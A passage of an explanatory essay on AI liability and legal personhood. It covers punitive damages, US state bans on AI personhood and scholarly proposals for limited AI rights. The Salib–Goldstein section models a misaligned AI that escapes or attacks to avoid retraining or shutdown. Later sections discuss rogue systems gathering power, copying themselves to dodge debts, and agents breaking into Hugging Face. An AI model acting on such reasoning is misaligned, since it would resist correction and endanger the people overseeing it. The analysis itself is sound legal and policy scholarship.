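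Existing law is also an obstacle to this use of punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in the drug case is 200 to one. In 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. In 1993, however, it had upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. Weil thinks state courts could relax the recklessness requirement but considers legislation more likely. Any statute would still be subject to the constitutional limits.

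Ramakrishnan and co-authors Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung raised broader concerns that strict liability would discourage innovation, that courts would move too slowly, and that reckless developers would ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Weil answers that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize useful research directly. Legislatures could announce the rules before any accident, because the expectation of paying changes behavior. They could also require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so that a developer who underestimates the risk still has to persuade an insurer.

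Van der Merwe and the others also suggested learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear plants to carry insurance and caps their liability beyond it. Weil does not defend this arrangement even for reactors, and thinks the safety rules that accompanied it almost stopped the development of nuclear power. But regulators know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody yet knows how to do that for AI of unlimited ability. Weil therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, and a cap would prevent them from bearing all of it. This is a good objection to a cap, although not knowing how to make such AI safe would also make insurers reluctant to sell the cover that Weil wants to require.

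None of the bills and statutes above includes punitive damages for near misses. Weil was still presenting the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in a February 2026 talk. Harvard College (2026) says in its announcement that he regularly consults with legislators.

Weil does not think liability can address every AI risk. A company in another country may be beyond the reach of American courts, and a private developer may be unable to defend its models against a foreign government's hackers. If Meta released a powerful model for anyone to download and Chinese companies learned enough from it to catch up, OpenAI might rush its next model and cause an accident. No court would hold Meta liable for that accident, so Weil accepts that governments may have to regulate the release of open models directly.

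## Legal personhood in AI policy since 2021

The liability measures of the 2020s all make a person or a company the defendant. Debate has since resumed over the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons, which the Commission's experts rejected in 2019. American legislators have begun forbidding AI personhood, though no one has tried it yet, while a few scholars argue that people would be safer if some AI systems could own property and make contracts.

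### The state bans

The first ban on legal personhood for AI had little to do with AI. Representative Tammy Nichols of Idaho introduced the bill in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, to deny personhood to natural features, animals, objects and AI. According to Liebman's review of the hearings in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Nichols wanted to stop groups from using personhood to block the use of natural resources, and said that the farm industry worried about rights for livestock. As an example of the danger from AI, she told colleagues that the machines at a robot brothel in Texas were about to receive workers' rights. A company had announced such a business in Houston in 2018, but the city council promptly prohibited it. Liebman counts the story among several that misrepresented the law.

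Nichols's first draft of the Idaho bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which, read literally, would have included humans and perhaps companies. She returned with a version that avoided both problems, and it took effect that July.

In Utah, Representative Walt Brooks complained that lawyers and environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. His 2024 law denies legal personhood to eleven categories, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The statute (Utah Code, *Legal Personhood*, 2024) applies to courts, rule-making agencies and the legislature, but a later legislature could repeal it, so in practice it restrains judges and officials. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which litigates on behalf of animals, sued to overturn it. According to Liebman, a trial judge dismissed the case in May 2025 without deciding whether the law was constitutional, but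 *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) described the case as pending a year later.

Liebman points out that North Dakota legislators removed a prohibition on legal personhood for AI from their bill before passing it, and replaced it with a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. The resulting law of April 2023 is therefore weaker than the ban described in Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) and most later accounts. The sponsor, Cole Christensen, had said that groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to phase out legislatures and strip the courts of authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*.

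Since 2025 the bills have mostly been about AI itself. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, chatbots that had run for office, and deaths linked to AI companions. The law took effect as Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

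The Ohio General Assembly's broader bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told NPR that he wanted to keep people and companies from shifting their guilt onto AI (Kaste, 2026, *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). He also gives a religious reason, that only humans bear the image of God, and hopes that enough state laws will persuade Congress to pass a national ban.

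Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Missouri House of Representatives' similar *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would also rule out marriage to an AI system. Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed the Kentucky bill to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

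AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted bills in twelve states by September 2026, four of which had become law. The table lists those four laws and the other proposals described here.

| State | Position in late 2026 | Key words or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to" AI, or recognize it |
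| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" for reading state statutes |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, algorithms, software or machines |
| Ohio | Not law by September; lapses if legislators do not pass it this year | No AI system "shall be granted the status of person" |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026, not law by September | Denies AI personhood |
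| Missouri | Not law by September | AI systems are "non-sentient entities" |
| Wisconsin | Not law by September | AI may not marry or hold other legal rights |
| Washington, South Carolina | Not law by September | Same eleven categories as Utah |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | AI is neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability |

Opposition to the bills has nearly vanished as their focus has shifted to AI. In Idaho and Utah, by Liebman's count, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the bills and Democrats 34 to 3 against. Tennessee's House passed its bill by 93 to 2 and Oklahoma's by 94 to 2, so most Democrats must have voted in favor or stayed away. Organized groups advocate for rivers and elephants in state politics, but almost none advocate for AI systems. Move to Amend (2026), a group that campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, also rejects such rights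 for AI.

### What the bans would change

Judges had shown little sign of making AI a legal person. In 2021 the law professor Nadia Banteka published a study of how American courts had treated artificial entities, such as companies and associations, since 1809. Banteka identified the conditions judges relied on when they recognized an entity as a legal person and counted how often they cited each one. The courts had been inconsistent, and Banteka concluded that their approach did not support personhood for AI and should also make legislators hesitate to grant it. Future judges need not follow past reasoning, and the companies in the sample, unlike some AI systems, could not hold a conversation. Still, the study suggests that the bans forbid something courts were unlikely to do.

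The sponsors' most practical concern is that a company could blame its software. Kalantry (2025) shares this concern in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, since victims who could sue only the AI might find that it had no assets. But California has addressed the problem more directly by barring defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. In the bakery case, this rule would stop the robot's maker from arguing that the robot had decided for itself not to slow down. The woman would still have to prove negligence or a defect. A ban on personhood would not help her on either point, because no court would have treated the robot as a defendant anyway.

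Most of the bans do not address LoPucki's warning about companies run by programs. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies, so a company put under a program's control by Bayern's method would arguably remain a legal person there. Ohio's bill comes closer because it would forbid AI systems from serving as corporate officers or managers and from owning property. A founder could still approve whatever the program proposed, but a prosecutor would then have a human to charge.

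Bills in Ohio and Missouri would also settle by law whether AI can be conscious. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It suggests making a ban expire after ten years unless legislators renew it. This would keep the liability rule in place while the science develops, and the sponsors would give up little.

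### Salib and Goldstein on keeping the peace

In the 2010s, supporters of legal status for machines mainly wanted a source of compensation for victims. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first posted in 2024, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asked instead how people could live alongside very capable AI systems whose goals they had failed to control.

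Suppose a company trains a system to design medicines, and the system turns out to care mostly about proving theorems. The company will want to retrain it or switch it off, either of which would end its work on theorems. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The law treats the system as property. It can keep nothing it earns, and nobody has to honor a promise made to it.
2. It therefore gains little by cooperating and risks everything by waiting, so its best chance of pursuing its goal may be to escape or attack first.
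3. Humans can work this out, which gives them a reason to destroy the system before it acts.
4. Both sides would prefer peace to a costly fight, but neither can rely on the other's promise.
5. If the system could own property, make contracts and sue those who wronged it, both sides could trade, and an attack would destroy the gains from future trade.

In an example with invented numbers, humans and the AI system each choose whether to attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other side gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both sides therefore attack and each get 1, although they could each have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

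If trade is worth another 4 to each side as long as peace lasts, each gets 7 when both hold back, which is more than the 5 from a surprise attack. The AI that designs medicines might work four days a week and spend its pay on computing time to work on theorems on the fifth. It no longer has to escape to get what it wants, and the company still gets its medicines.

Salib and Goldstein compare this with the way trade discourages war between countries. They prefer many small exchanges to one grand treaty because each exchange risks little and gives each side evidence that the other keeps its word. A ban on cruelty, like those that protect animals, would not have the same effect, because it would give neither side anything to lose by attacking. The argument requires only that the system has goals and can plan, not that it is conscious.

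### Objections to the bargain

Trade makes peace possible in the example but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0. Small exchanges may build enough trust to overcome this, but they take time, and the first system to pose a serious danger might not leave much time.

The bargain also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein can appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system writes a legal brief in one minute and inspects a building in ten, while a human needs ten hours and one hour. The system could write ten briefs in the time it takes to inspect one building, so it gains by paying a human to inspect. But this shows only that trade is better for the system than doing everything itself.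 A system able to seize the land, food and electricity that humans need might find them worth more than the inspections. If the gain from trade in the earlier example fell from 4 to 1, peace would be worth 4 and a surprise attack would again be the better choice.

Owning property could help an AI system sooner become strong enough to win a conflict with humans easily, because a system with money can buy computing power and hire people. According to an AI Frontiers article that opposes state bans on AI personhood, legal rights might help a rogue system accumulate wealth and power, though a sufficiently powerful system might manage this without them. A bargain that grants AI systems property rights is therefore most useful while a system is strong enough to be dangerous but too weak to win easily, and it may shorten that period.

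The rights would also be only as reliable as the government that granted them, because a legislature can repeal a statute. An AI system that plans years ahead would take this into account. If legislators made the rights irrevocable to reassure it, they would give up a means of control. A 2017 proposal in the European Parliament to give robots a right to exist raised a similar problem.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to reconcile AI rights with the power to shut an AI down by balancing rights against each other and requiring due process, meaning a fair procedure before the state takes something away. Its strongest premise is that humans would have a right to protection from an AI person, whatever rights that person had. In an emergency, the procedure can come later: American officials can already seize spoiled food before holding a hearing, and a court could treat a dangerous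 AI system the same way. But the more easily officials can do this, the less the system's property protects it and the less reason it has to restrain itself.

A court would also have to identify the legal person. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge who thinks courts may need to separate an AI system's acts from those of its user, asked NPR how anyone could put a model on trial when it runs across the cloud. The 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could count as one defendant or 700. A program that owes money might copy itself and leave the debt with the original, much as LoPucki's rogue program could abandon its company.

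Nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would work on AI systems. Unlike the robots that Lemley and Casey described, a newer system might respond to a penalty that nobody had written into its code, because it has goals that money can advance. Researchers could test this, since it is a claim about how training shapes AI systems. AI Frontiers suggests trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale, but doubts that today's language models should have any.

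### The case for keeping AI a tool

The fullest conservative reply is Ehrett's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group concerned with marriage and family life. Unlike Banteka, Ehrett thinks some jurisdictions will probably recognize legal rights for AI. Ehrett expects that this would make it harder for victims to hold AI companies liable, increase the companies' political power, and lead more people to choose AI partners over marriage and family. Ehrett also expects that a society that based personhood on intelligence would come to value people with disabilities less.

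The first is the best supported, since Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had illustrated that danger with the Tin Council. The second is plausible if AI systems could vote or give money to candidates, because a company could make as many copies of them as it liked, but few of the proposals for limited rights include either right. The predictions about marriage and disability concern what people would come to believe, and a right to enforce a contract seems unlikely to change beliefs about either much.

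Ehrett also sees a less obvious route to personhood in the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, where Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source. But that argument protects the company, which is already a legal person, so a state ban on AI personhood would not block that defense.

Ehrett prefers that courts treat AI as a tool and apply product liability. Where a judge considers a system too independent for that, Ehrett turns to New York cases about two captive chimpanzees, in which an appeals court refused to recognize them as persons because they could not bear legal duties. This precedent could work against Ehrett's conclusion, because an AI system with a bank account, unlike a chimpanzee, might be able to keep a contract and pay a fine.

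### Limited status, one right at a time

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve particular problems. On this view, lawmakers could separate the bundle and give an AI system only the parts a situation requires, without having to choose between treating it as a tool and treating it as a full person.

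If a program kept renting servers and selling a service after its owner died, and it cheated a customer, a court might let the customer sue the program and seize its funds, as creditors can with a ship. The program would gain no right to vote, speak or continue running. This limited status is more modest than Salib and Goldstein's proposal and easier to reverse. Leibo and colleagues also warn that developers can exploit people by making a product seem like a person, which is close to what Setzer's mother alleged.

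Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, doubt that such mixtures would last. They think the law is coherent enough if it treats the systems of 2025 as objects. For some future systems, they tentatively favor the kind of legal identity that humans have, with rights that a government cannot trade away. Their concern about coherence is reasonable, but companies have had a partial set of rights for centuries. The greater difficulty for Leibo and colleagues is that each new right would put an AI system, or its owner, in a better position to ask for the next.

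Official interest has been cautious. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI and the law. It described "liability gaps", in which no person or company is responsible for the harm an AI system does, and raised legal personality for AI as one possible but radical answer. The commission made no recommendation. It thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the step, but that AI was developing fast enough to make the question worth discussing now. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues more firmly that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but none has to, and that all should refrain for now.

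Solum, whose 1992 essay began much of this debate, told NPR in 2026 that the law could make AI systems "limited-purpose legal persons" tomorrow, able to sue, own shares and write checks. He would not hold today's models criminally liable, because they lack the capacities of a moral being.
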